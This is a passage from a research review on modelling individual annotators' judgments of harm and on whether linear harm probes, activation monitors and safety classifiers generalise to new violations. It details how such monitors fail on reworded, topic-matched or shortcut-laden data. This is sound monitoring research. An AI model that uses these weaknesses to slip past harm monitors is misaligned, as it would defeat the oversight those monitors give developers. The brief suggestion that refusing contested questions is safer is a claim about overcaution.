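These percentages are shares of the information in past ratings, which covers only a small part of how a person judges. On DICES, knowing someone's past ratings removed 16% of the loss, and the short text removed 11%. Accuracy was 71.8% with the text alone, 75.7% with the short text and 77.0% with past ratings, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 70.4% of the time. Some of the remaining error comes from slips that no description could predict, but nobody measured how much.

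The 100% level also represents only a few ratings, at most 16 on DICES, given directly to the decoder. The encoder read all the ratings set aside for it, and DICES annotators had about 400 each, so a short text could summarise hundreds of ratings. That text still gave the decoder less information than eight example ratings did (0.089 nats) and only slightly more than four did (0.066 nats).

Each "annotator" in ValuePrism is a value, right or duty, such as a duty to protect others, so its true description is known. This allows a direct check that isn't possible for people, who have no true description to compare with. Given the true description, the decoder gained 0.358 nats, more than it gained from 32 past ratings. The encoder's texts kept 94% of the information in the ratings, but only 80% of the information in the true description.

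Prediction accuracy also depends on the encoder, the model that writes each annotator's description. The figures above come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the three tested. On DICES, descriptions from the two smaller models made predictions worse than having no description. Newer models may write better descriptions, but Sorensen and colleagues tested only models from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 families.

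### A few types of annotator

The team also tried sharing a few value profiles among all annotators instead of using one per person. They took 100 profiles, calculated how well each one predicted each person's known ratings, and searched for the set of two, four or eight that worked best when each person was assigned to one profile. Unlike most methods of grouping by similarity, this one doesn't require annotators to have rated the same texts.

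Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in past ratings on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA (56% in the paper's detailed results). On hate speech and moral judgments, two clusters kept none, and eight kept only 46% and 23% respectively. The two DICES descriptions differ mainly in how easily a person takes offence. With four DICES clusters, people of different ages, genders, ethnicities and education levels were spread almost evenly across the clusters, whereas the OpinionQA clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives.

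DICES annotators were easier to predict when grouped into eight clusters (93%) than when each had a text of their own (71%). This is probably because the clustering checks each description against the person's ratings, while the encoder writes one without testing it. A developer could probably improve the individual texts by generating several for each person and keeping the one that best predicts their ratings.

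If two types of annotator explain most of the predictable disagreement on a dataset, a developer can store very little about each person. But the share explained is an average over all texts, and objections to religious jokes may hardly affect it. A believer who tolerates rudeness in general but rejects jokes about their faith would probably be classed as the tolerant type, and the decoder would then predict that they accept those jokes.

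### The limits of demographic prediction

Other studies disagree about how much demographics help. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2023 that layers for single attributes, such as an age band, predicted no better than layers for randomly shuffled groups. The 2026 paper found that richer combinations of attributes helped substantially. Combinations can help more because some attributes, such as being young and being religious, may matter only together. However, combinations also come closer to identifying one person.

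The choice of baseline explains some of the conflict. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that several studies reporting gains from demographics used a baseline model given only the text, and never compared against one that was also given the annotator's identity. Demographics may have helped in those studies only because they partly identify the annotator.

A person's comments on similar cases seem to predict their judgments better than their demographics do. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behaviour, and found demographics more useful than any other kind of self-disclosed fact. Five of the user's own comments on similar cases were more useful than demographics, but adding many more comments made the predictions worse. *ExpertIVS* (2026) simulates people from written accounts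 of their values. When those accounts already gave direct evidence of the values, removing demographics lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%.

Even where demographic records do little to improve a system's predictions, Sorensen and colleagues note that they are still useful for checking whether it predicts some groups' judgments less accurately than others'.

### Vectors inferred from a person's choices

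An early way to personalise a reward model was variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder reads a few comparisons by one person and produces a vector $z$, and the reward model takes the vector as a second input:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A,z) - r(B,z)\big)$$

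The same joke can then score high for one $z$ and low for another. The encoder outputs a bell curve of possible vectors, and training penalises curves that differ from a fixed standard curve. This discourages the encoder from memorising individual answers. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person was.

The team tested the method on two simulated types of user, one preferring the more helpful reply and the other the more honest one. The method predicted 74.75% of their choices, compared with 49.84% for a single reward model. The single model could not have done much better than chance, because the team had removed the pairs of replies on which the two types agreed. With four types, the method predicted 61.49% of choices and the single model 53.48%.

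The penalty in the training loss can also make the vectors useless. It falls to zero if the encoder outputs the standard curve for everyone, but then the vector contains nothing about the person. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this collapse happened in training, and that replacing a person's vector with random noise hardly changed the predictions. Developers who use such vectors should run the same check, because a collapsed model still produces scores that look personal.

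Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, don't need to know who made each comparison. Like Luo and colleagues, they apply principal component analysis to the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected options, here using the crowd's comparisons. A new user then answers some questions, and each resulting direction gets a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the user's answers. If the means for two directions are 0.9 and 0.3, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

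The tests used simulated driving and robot tasks, not text, and the simulated users had different goals. On a reaching task with four goals, the anonymous method predicted 93.5% of new users' choices, compared with 52.0% for variational preference learning and 54.7% for a single reward model. In a simulated kitchen with four possible chores, the anonymous method predicted 72.2% of choices, but the robot trained on its scores completed the user's preferred chore less than 5% of the time. A version given the annotator's identity for each comparison predicted 78.4% of choices, and its robot completed the preferred chore 66% of the time.

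### A small set of reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents the population of annotators without describing any individual. The method trains several reward functions and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the functions that score one reply higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that reply. If 80% of annotators prefer the joke to a plain explanation, five equally weighted functions would be calibrated on that pair if four of them scored the joke higher.

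A small set of functions is enough for a good approximation. Copying the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen annotators gives an expected squared error of at most $1/(4k)$, the maximum variance of a share in a random sample of that size. With 25 functions the error is at most 0.01, so the shares are typically off by ten percentage points or less, however many annotators or replies there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the team trains one function at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones.

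On four datasets, sets of two to four reward functions matched the share of annotators who preferred each reply better than any single function could. The comparison favors the sets because it allows the single function only a yes or no on each pair. If 74% of annotators prefer a reply, that function is off by at least 26 points, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 74% exactly. The advantage of a set is that each function represents one consistent viewpoint, so a developer can use each to train a separate chatbot.

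However, the viewpoints may not match those of any real annotator. Suppose 20% of annotators reject a joke about one religion, and 20% reject a joke about another in reply to a different question. One function could reject both jokes, or two functions could each reject a different one, and both sets would match the data perfectly. Halpern and colleagues explain that anonymous percentages can't show which set is right.

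The team also shows how to remove extreme functions, measuring extremeness by how often a function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator across all topics. A function that differs from the majority only about religious jokes would be kept, but one that represents people who object to many things the majority accepts might be removed. With a cut-off of six times the lowest achievable disagreement, the theorem guarantees only that the removed functions make up no more than a fifth of the total weight, which is the size of the minority in the running example.

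### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose whose judgments count by filling a jury's twelve seats according to characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The system draws 100 juries that fit the specification from the dataset's annotators. For each jury, it predicts every member's rating of the comment and averages the ratings. It then uses the median of the 100 averages as the final rating.

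The model's design is based on film recommendation systems. It combines a text embedding with a vector for each annotator and a vector for each group they belong to, so it can learn what members of a group have in common and how each member differs. The team used 107,620 social media comments that annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. For individual ratings, the average error was 0.90 with a standard classifier, 0.81 when the model's input included only annotators' groups, and 0.61 when it also included each annotator's identity. Among Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 with the standard classifier to 0.65.

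Identifying the annotator helped a great deal, even though most annotators had rated only about 20 comments. Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite with a similar number of ratings per person, but they added annotators' ID numbers to the text their model read, and a number in text is harder to learn from than a separate vector for each annotator.

To test whether operators would want a different mix of annotators from the dataset's, the team asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose a jury, and analysed 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the pool of annotators behind the standard classifier. Using the juries changed an average of 13.6% of the classifier's decisions from toxic to non-toxic or the reverse. The changes fell mostly on divisive comments. Two annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose label changed, and 37.2% on the rest.

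Part of the 13.6% probably comes from the jury model's greater accuracy and not from the moderators' choices. On comments with ten annotators, it predicted their average rating with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for a standard classifier, so the two models' predictions would sometimes differ even for the same annotators. Testing a jury with the same mix of annotators as the dataset would show how many decisions change for this reason.

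A jury can also outvote a minority that the operator meant to protect. If 80% of believers and 5% of other people object to the joke, a jury of twelve with six believers has on average 5.1 members who object, too few to block it. The jury needs eight believers before a majority objects on average. The system can find this number by searching for the smallest change of membership that would reverse the decision. An operator can also reserve seats by topic, for example for women when a comment concerns women's rights, but someone must then decide which group each comment concerns.

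### Whose objection prevails

A developer can sometimes avoid the choice when conversations are private. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that personalisation serves people with minority preferences better without making anyone else worse off. A chatbot could explain the religious practice plainly to believers and joke about it with users who enjoy that.

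The argument works for preferences about length or technical detail, where nobody minds what other users read. But people who object to an output often object to others seeing it too. Some of the sixteen believers, for example, may object to the chatbot mocking their religion to anyone, so hiding the joke from them would not resolve their objection. A public post or a community-wide filter also requires one decision for everyone.

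Gârbacea responds to such worries, and to the risk of filter bubbles and manipulation, with bounded personalisation, in which everyone's chatbot obeys the same safety limits and adapts only within them. This is a sensible way to keep one user's tastes from unlocking dangerous instructions. But people who disagree about the joke would then disagree about where the limit should lie, and the developer would still need a rule for combining their judgments.

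Predicting each person's judgment separately allows more rules for combining judgments, such as a veto for the people concerned, but the predictions are hard to add up. Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards their model learned had very different scales for different people, so they replaced each reward with the reply's Borda count for that person alone. This puts everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but again leaves out how strongly each person objects.

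Halpern and colleagues suggest several ways to use a set of reward functions, including showing users several replies or letting them choose a viewpoint. Picking a viewpoint at random, in proportion to its weight, keeps replies varied, but in the example the model would tell the joke 80% of the time, including to believers. For highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

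Jury learning at least makes the choice visible. Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions, and they insist that whoever deploys the classifier remains responsible.

### Rare views, privacy and stereotypes

A method that infers a person's views from past ratings can't learn their views on a subject those ratings didn't cover. If one text in 200 breaks a community's rule about naming the dead, a person with 16 past ratings has an 8% chance of having rated one. Juries have a similar problem with small groups, because the system doesn't seat members of a group with too few annotators. In the moderators' study, the team dropped about 4% of the requested seats because the dataset lacked enough people with the requested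 combination of characteristics.

Better questions can reduce the number each annotator has to answer. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues picked the questions that would reveal most about the user, and needed half as many to match the performance of randomly chosen ones. People can also describe their values directly. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 959 people in the United States completed a 57-item questionnaire that gives scores on 19 broad values, such as tradition or security. These scores would probably miss a specific taboo, but a person could state it in a short text. If someone writes that the names of the dead must not appear, a decoder built on a language model may be able to apply the rule even if no other annotator shares it.

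A description that predicts someone's objections may also expose their religion or politics. The value profile clusters for OpinionQA nearly reproduced political ideology, although the encoder was not given it. *ExpertIVS* tried to recover demographic facts from its descriptions of people's values and was right between 39.5% of the time in Kenya and 59.2% in the United Kingdom, which it describes as limited. The privacy risk depends on which facts were recovered and how well one could have guessed them without the descriptions. Shared clusters reduce the risk because the developer can store a cluster number instead of a personal description, and training on anonymous comparisons avoids keeping a record of each annotator. Both protections are harder to use in jury learning, because it requires data on the characteristics by which operators choose jury members, and some of these, such as sexual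 orientation, are highly private.

Value profiles are meant to avoid judging people by their group, but they can produce stereotypes of their own. The encoder's instructions allow speculation as long as the list is exhaustive. The encoder might infer from one objection to the joke that the annotator is devout, when they only thought the joke was unkind to a user who had asked in earnest. The decoder could then predict objections to blasphemy or alcohol that the person doesn't have. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values can explain the same ratings, and suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own. Because a profile is a short text, an annotator can find and delete "devout", which they couldn't do with a vector.

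## Whether one direction inside a model stands for harm in general

Some researchers represent harm of every kind with a single vector, whereas methods that represent annotators separately store something about each person or viewpoint. When a language model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A harm direction is a vector in the space of these activations along which harmful and harmless texts separate. It contains only as many numbers as one layer's activations for one token, from 896 in a small model to 5,120 in some larger ones.

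If one direction covered every kind of harm, developers could collect judgments on a few obvious cases and rely on the language model's concept of harm for the rest, including less obvious cases such as religious jokes.

### From two averages to one direction

The simplest method starts with some texts labelled harmful and others labelled harmless. A developer runs them through the model and picks one layer. The activations of each text's tokens then have to become a single list, for example by keeping only the last token's numbers or by taking the highest value of each number across all the tokens. If $\mu_H$ is the average list for harmful texts and $\mu_N$ the average for harmless ones, the harm direction $w$ and the score $s$ of a new text with activations $x$ are

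$$w = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot x$$

Suppose each text had only two activations, averaging (4, 1) for harmful texts and (1, 5) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (3, −4), by its length, 5, gives $w$ = (0.6, −0.8). A new text with activations (3, 2) scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2. The harmful average scores 1.6 and the harmless average −3.4, so a threshold halfway between them, at −0.9, would flag the new text. Other linear probes find the vector by training on the labels instead of averaging, but they score texts the same way.

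Subtracting one group's average from the other's keeps every average difference between them, whatever its cause. Llorente-Saguer found that all the harmful prompts in the widely used AdvBench dataset ended with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset ended with punctuation. This cue alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. A direction fitted to the unedited prompts could therefore partly represent full stops.

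A direction that represented harm in general would have to give high scores to kinds of harm absent from its training data and low scores to harmless texts that share wording or a topic with harmful ones. It also shouldn't change much with technical choices, such as which tokens the researcher takes activations from. High accuracy on more texts from the training datasets doesn't show that a direction meets any of these conditions.

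### Two studies with opposite results

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) concluded that probes mostly learn superficial patterns, whereas Llorente-Saguer concluded that harmful intent can be recovered as a stable direction. The two sets of experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Wang and colleagues | Llorente-Saguer |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 4 to 72 billion | 0.5 to 1.3 billion, and up to 9 billion in one family |
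| Activations used | Last token, last layer | Highest values across all tokens, best layer |
| Harmful training texts | BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions | AdvBench |
| Harmless training texts | Alpaca | Alpaca |
| New harmful texts | HarmBench and AdvBench | HarmBench and JailbreakBench |
| New harmless texts | Dolly | XSTest |
| Measure | Share correct at a fixed boundary | AUROC, and catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |

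The probes that Wang and colleagues tested were 98.8% to 100% accurate on prompts from their training datasets. On new datasets, they caught 0% to 43% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites without changing their meaning, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them. A classifier based on word counts was 84% to 100% accurate on the original prompts. That comparison used only familiar datasets, so it shows that wording is enough to tell the datasets apart but doesn't show that probes rely on wording alone.

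When the team asked three of the language models themselves whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time.

Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in 12 models, using 100 examples per class. The difference between the two class averages gave an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 71% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adjusting the direction so that harmful prompts outranked harmless ones as often as possible raised these figures to 0.982 and 80%. More than half of the harmful test prompts, and two thirds of the harmless ones, came from the datasets used for fitting, which raises the average. But the adjusted direction still had an AUROC of about 0.96 on the new harmful datasets alone, measured against Alpaca prompts.

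### What could explain the gap

Model size is a poor explanation for the different results. Wang and colleagues found failures even at four billion parameters, and on AdvBench the larger Gemma and Llama models did worse than the smaller ones. Llorente-Saguer found AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 in models of up to nine billion parameters.

The choice of measure matters more, because a probe can rank the texts in a new dataset well and still miss most of the harmful ones if all its scores shift downwards. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in another dataset, OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues used the boundary that each probe had learned in training, whereas Llorente-Saguer derived the catch rate from the test data itself, which corrects for any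 such shift.

But a better threshold could not have brought the first study's probes up to 80%. They caught at most 43% of the new harmful prompts, even while wrongly flagging at least 5% of Dolly prompts. A stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of Dolly prompts could not have caught more. The probes must therefore have ranked many harmful prompts below harmless ones.

They may have done so because their harmful and harmless training texts differed in form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mainly of instructions. A probe could separate the two by treating questions as harmful, and would then miss the harmful instructions in AdvBench. Llorente-Saguer used instructions for both classes, so this shortcut wasn't available. The test with rephrased rewrites supports the general idea that probes respond to form. However, neither study compared probes trained on classes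 that shared a form with probes trained on classes that didn't, so this explanation for the gap is a conjecture.

It is probably also incomplete. For the rewriting experiment, Wang and colleagues also trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, the same datasets Llorente-Saguer used. Those probes still flagged about three quarters of the harmless AdvBench rewrites, so they had learned something narrower about AdvBench's phrasing even though both classes were instructions.

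One narrower cue could be the final full stop, which Llorente-Saguer removed before fitting anything. Wang and colleagues read activations at the last token, where punctuation would be easiest to detect. Their probes were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data even at the first layer, where little information from earlier words has been combined with the last token. This is consistent with a cue at the end of the text. But by Llorente-Saguer's count, no prompts in HarmBench or JailbreakBench end with punctuation, and probes trained on those datasets flagged harmless rewrites about as often. Punctuation therefore can't be the only cue, and only repeating Wang and colleagues' study with punctuation removed would show how much it contributed.

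### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests Llorente-Saguer's training method on harder, better-matched data. Schwarz adapted the method to five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, again using 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca and stripping the final punctuation. The main test used 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software during an authorised investigation.

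The directions' AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test with AdvBench and XSTest, but only between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs of harmful and harmless requests. With thresholds set to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench prompts, the directions caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The highest rate was in the Llama model, where the direction blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

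The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but that isn't enough for a usable filter. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about explosives score 5 and 4, and the two about shoplifting score 2 and 1. The order within both pairs is right, but any threshold that catches the harmful shoplifting request also blocks the harmless one about explosives. The direction mostly measures how dangerous the topic is. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some pairs and tested them on others, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%.

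Other kinds of probe trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. But probes trained on labelled pairs could separate harmful requests from harmless ones in all three models that Schwarz tested this way. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but training on the broad data had not isolated it.

These results also make a low block rate on XSTest's harmless prompts less reassuring. Those prompts use alarming words, as in a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Schwarz's directions blocked few of them despite doing badly on the pairs. XSTest consists largely of questions, so a direction fitted to AdvBench's harmful instructions may accept XSTest's prompts partly because they are phrased as questions.

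Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, whose harmful prompts contain the same alarming words as its harmless ones. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text, so they relied on more than vocabulary. Their advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where they scored 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64. At their default threshold, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

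In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found a similar pattern in 15 models. All their activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar data. On reworded requests, a published monitor based on average activations had a median AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for a word-count classifier. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class reached 0.81, but a classifier using ordinary sentence embeddings reached 0.79 with the same examples.

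### Two readings of the same layer

The choice of tokens can greatly change the direction. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer computed two harm directions from the same layer and the same formatted prompts. One used the highest value of each activation across the prompt, and the other used only the last token before the model's reply. The average angle between them was 73 degrees.

Identical directions would be 0 degrees apart, and the angle between two random vectors with about a thousand dimensions is nearly always within a few degrees of 90. At 73 degrees, the two directions have a cosine of 0.29, so they are partly aligned but mostly differ. Each still separated harmful from harmless prompts when Llorente-Saguer applied it to the other's activations, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99.

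This can happen when harmful texts differ from harmless ones in several ways at once. Suppose every harmful training text mentions weapons and asks for instructions, and the harmless texts do neither. A direction for weapons and a direction for requesting instructions can be at right angles even though each separates the training texts perfectly. A history of artillery mentions weapons but doesn't ask for instructions, so it would score high on the first direction and low on the second. Two directions can therefore both classify the obvious cases correctly without representing the same concept.

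Part of the angle between Llorente-Saguer's two directions may arise because the second represents an upcoming refusal as well as harm. Mishra and colleagues compared scores at the last token of the user's request with scores at the last token before the reply. Scores at the end of the request mostly reflected the request and depended little on whether that particular model would refuse it, while scores just before the reply followed each model's own decision to refuse. These positions don't exactly match Llorente-Saguer's, because the first direction used activations from the whole prompt. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the measurements can't settle whether the directions are two views of one feature or two separate features.

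A probe can still work after the harm direction has turned by a large angle. Tsatsos compared four base models with further-trained versions of them. The harm direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the original probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. But in the Gemma 3 family, Llorente-Saguer found that the direction turned by 73 degrees between the base and chat versions. The base model's direction caught only 18% of harmful prompts in the chat version at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75% for a newly fitted direction.

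The idea of one harm concept also fits some models better than others. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether a direction learned from some datasets of malicious prompts worked on a dataset left out of training. The AUROC was 0.96 in a Qwen model, 0.93 in a Llama model and 0.74 in a Gemma model. Gemma's AUROC rose to 0.93 when each prompt was followed by a short instruction to classify it. In Llama and Gemma, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking of prompts about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement didn't come mainly from naming the concept of harm.

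Directions can also change with depth inside one model. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared directions for self-harm in the first and last thirds of four models' layers and found angles of roughly 68 to 82 degrees between them. In the Gemma model, the signal was spread across many dimensions instead of lying along one.

A harm direction also need not match how a model represents moral judgments. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), in GPT-OSS and some other reasoning models, about 85% of the harm direction lay outside the part of the activation space related to moral judgments, although the two overlapped moderately in OLMo-3. A direction that separates requests for dangerous instructions from harmless requests may therefore capture little of why someone finds a joke degrading.

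### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Another way to look for a general concept of harm is to compute a direction for each kind of harm and compare the directions. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, did this for 55 subcategories, including racial hatred, employment scams and weapons. For each subcategory, they trained a linear probe in a Llama model to separate ten harmful prompts from ten Alpaca prompts. They then calculated how many dimensions the 55 directions span.

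In every layer but one, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the variance, so the 55 vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The team interprets this as evidence that harmfulness occupies a very low-dimensional space.

The shared comparison with Alpaca offers a less interesting explanation. Each vector points from ordinary Alpaca instructions towards one kind of harmful prompt, so all of them contain whatever distinguishes the harmful dataset from Alpaca, including its style. The calculation counts this common part because it doesn't subtract the average vector first. Suppose each kind of harm lies one unit from the centre of the harmful prompts, and Alpaca lies $a$ units away in an unrelated direction. For simple differences of averages, the common part then accounts for

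$$\frac{a^2}{1+a^2}$$

of the total. This reaches 95% when $a$ is about 4.4, even if the kinds of harm differ from one another in as many ways as possible. A better test would compare each kind of harm with harmless texts on the same topic.

The probes' highest-scoring words also suggest that they measured more than harm. The probes for weapons and data theft shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". When Shah and colleagues combined all 55 probes and tested them on harmful prompts from HarmBench and ordinary maths problems, average accuracy was about 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

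One direction didn't contain all the relevant information either. After removing each probe's direction from the recorded activations, the team trained new probes that were again accurate on the original kinds of prompt. The new directions were also similar to one another, though less so than the first set. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that a linear probe can be too simple. Adding terms for combinations of activations to one raised accuracy by up to 10% on some models and some categories of harmful prompt.

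There is better evidence of overlap between different harms when a model produces them. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that several kinds of harmful response depend on some of the same parameters. They also found that generating harmful responses is separable from recognising harm, so the shared parameters don't establish a single direction for recognition.

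### A harmful request and an unacceptable output

Most of these directions score the user's request, whereas annotators who judge outputs assess the chatbot's response. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues at Fujitsu, 2026) tested the two separately. In one example, a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests correctly gave this case a high score, 0.998, and a probe trained to predict unsafe responses correctly gave it a low one, 0.069.

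In a larger comparison, probes for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.98 at identifying those requests but only 0.83 at identifying unsafe responses. Even 0.83 may overstate how much the probes reveal about responses. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, the model refuses 70% of those, and it never responds unsafely to a harmless request. A probe that recognises harmful requests perfectly but can't predict refusals would still have an AUROC of 0.79 for unsafe responses, because all of them follow harmful requests.

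Activations can predict the response if researchers train a probe for that purpose. Li and colleagues trained new probes on labels for the responses, using only the activations before the model began to write. The AUROC was 0.983 for Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 for three other models. The Llama probe still reached 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it did more than separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Language models supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with those models, not with people.

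Response labels can also be wrong in simple ways. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for standard phrases. When 135 of the remaining replies to harmful requests were checked, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

The opposite error matters more for the running example. The user asked a respectful question about a religious practice, and the chatbot added the joke, so even a perfect detector of harmful requests would give this conversation a low score and miss all twenty objections.

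### Whose idea of harm

The datasets behind these directions reflect the judgments of a few particular people and systems. XSTest's labels record which prompts its creators think a well-calibrated model should refuse. Tsatsos notes that OR-Bench's labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process and aren't an independent measure of harm. Schwarz used language models to draft the matched pairs, then labelled every pair by hand using a written rubric. These tests give each text one label, so they can't show how many people would object to it, or which people.

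Most of the training prompts are also easy to judge. Few people would dispute that a request for help with a bombing is more harmful than a request for tips on staying healthy. A direction could separate such prompts accurately and still score the joke as believers would, as most annotators would, or at random.

DICES, the Google dataset in which every annotator judged the same 350 conversations, would allow a better test. Researchers could fit a direction to obvious cases and check whether its scores for these conversations rise with the share of annotators who object. Even if the scores matched those shares perfectly, they would not show who objects, and soft labels have the same limit.

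Researchers could instead fit a separate direction to each group's judgments. The angle between the directions would be a poor measure of how much the groups disagree, since directions 73 degrees apart can classify obvious cases similarly. Comparing the directions' scores on texts that divide the groups would be more informative, as would checking each direction's scores against new judgments from the group it was fitted to.

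## Whether classifiers and written policies cover new kinds of violation

Annotators can't judge every kind of violation in advance, so safety classifiers and reward models, like harm directions, have to handle violations unlike those in their training data. How well they handle a new violation depends on what is new about it.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on annotators' objections to replies that mock one religion's practices. A later violation can differ from the training data in at least five ways.

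| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | The same joke in slang or in another language |
| Topic | A joke that mocks a different religion |
| Category | Instructions for forging a prescription |
| Rule | A community asks the chatbot never to name its dead |
| Setting | An agent, asked to update a congregation's website, posts the joke there |

A classifier that catches one kind of new violation may still miss the next, because each kind removes something the classifier could have relied on. A paraphrase of the joke keeps its subject. A joke about another religion keeps the mocking tone, but instructions for forging a prescription have neither. In the agent example, the wording may be familiar, and the violation is the act of posting it.

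A classifier can't learn a new rule from old labels. Suppose annotators in two communities have given identical labels to every text so far, but one community now bans naming the dead and the other wants obituaries to name them. A classifier trained on the old labels would give both communities the same answer about an obituary that names the dead person, so it would be wrong for one of them. It needs either new labels or the rule itself.

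### Removing topics from the training data

Researchers usually test whether a classifier covers a new topic or category by removing it from the training data and using it only for testing. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with LEG, a classifier for users' requests. Its two scoring layers share one network. One labels the request safe or unsafe, and the other marks the words that justify the label. The version in this test has 86 million parameters, while many safety classifiers have several billion.

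The researchers picked four topics at random from WildGuardMix, trained a model without any examples of them, and compared it with a model trained on the full dataset.

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

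The share of copyright violations the classifier caught may have fallen further than its F1 score did. WildGuardMix assigns these topics to unsafe requests, so the test for each topic probably contained no safe requests that the classifier could wrongly flag. In that case, an F1 of 62.2% means the classifier caught 45% of the copyright violations, down from 77%, and the test couldn't show whether it had started to flag more harmless requests.

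Disinformation was not really a new topic, because WildGuardMix has a separate category for causing material harm by spreading misinformation, and those examples stayed in the training data. Fraud also has related categories, such as cyberattacks and requests for private information. Copyright has no obviously related category. A request to print a whole novel also lacks the alarming words that requests about violence usually contain, which LEG's underlying language model would have learned long before it was trained on safety labels.

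Another of Islam and Surdeanu's experiments makes their conclusion that LEG doesn't depend on memorised words for each topic less certain. They hid the three words that LEG had marked most confidently as unsafe, then classified the requests again. For a larger version trained and tested on Aegis 2.0, another public safety dataset, F1 fell from 87.8% to 37.8%. Part of that fall is correct behaviour, because hiding "bomb" in a request for bomb-making instructions removes the harm. But a classifier that relies on a few words will have trouble with violations that lack them. On WildGuardMix, the dataset in the held-out test, F1 fell only from 88.0% to 77.7%, so dependence on a few words is unlikely to fully explain the copyright result.

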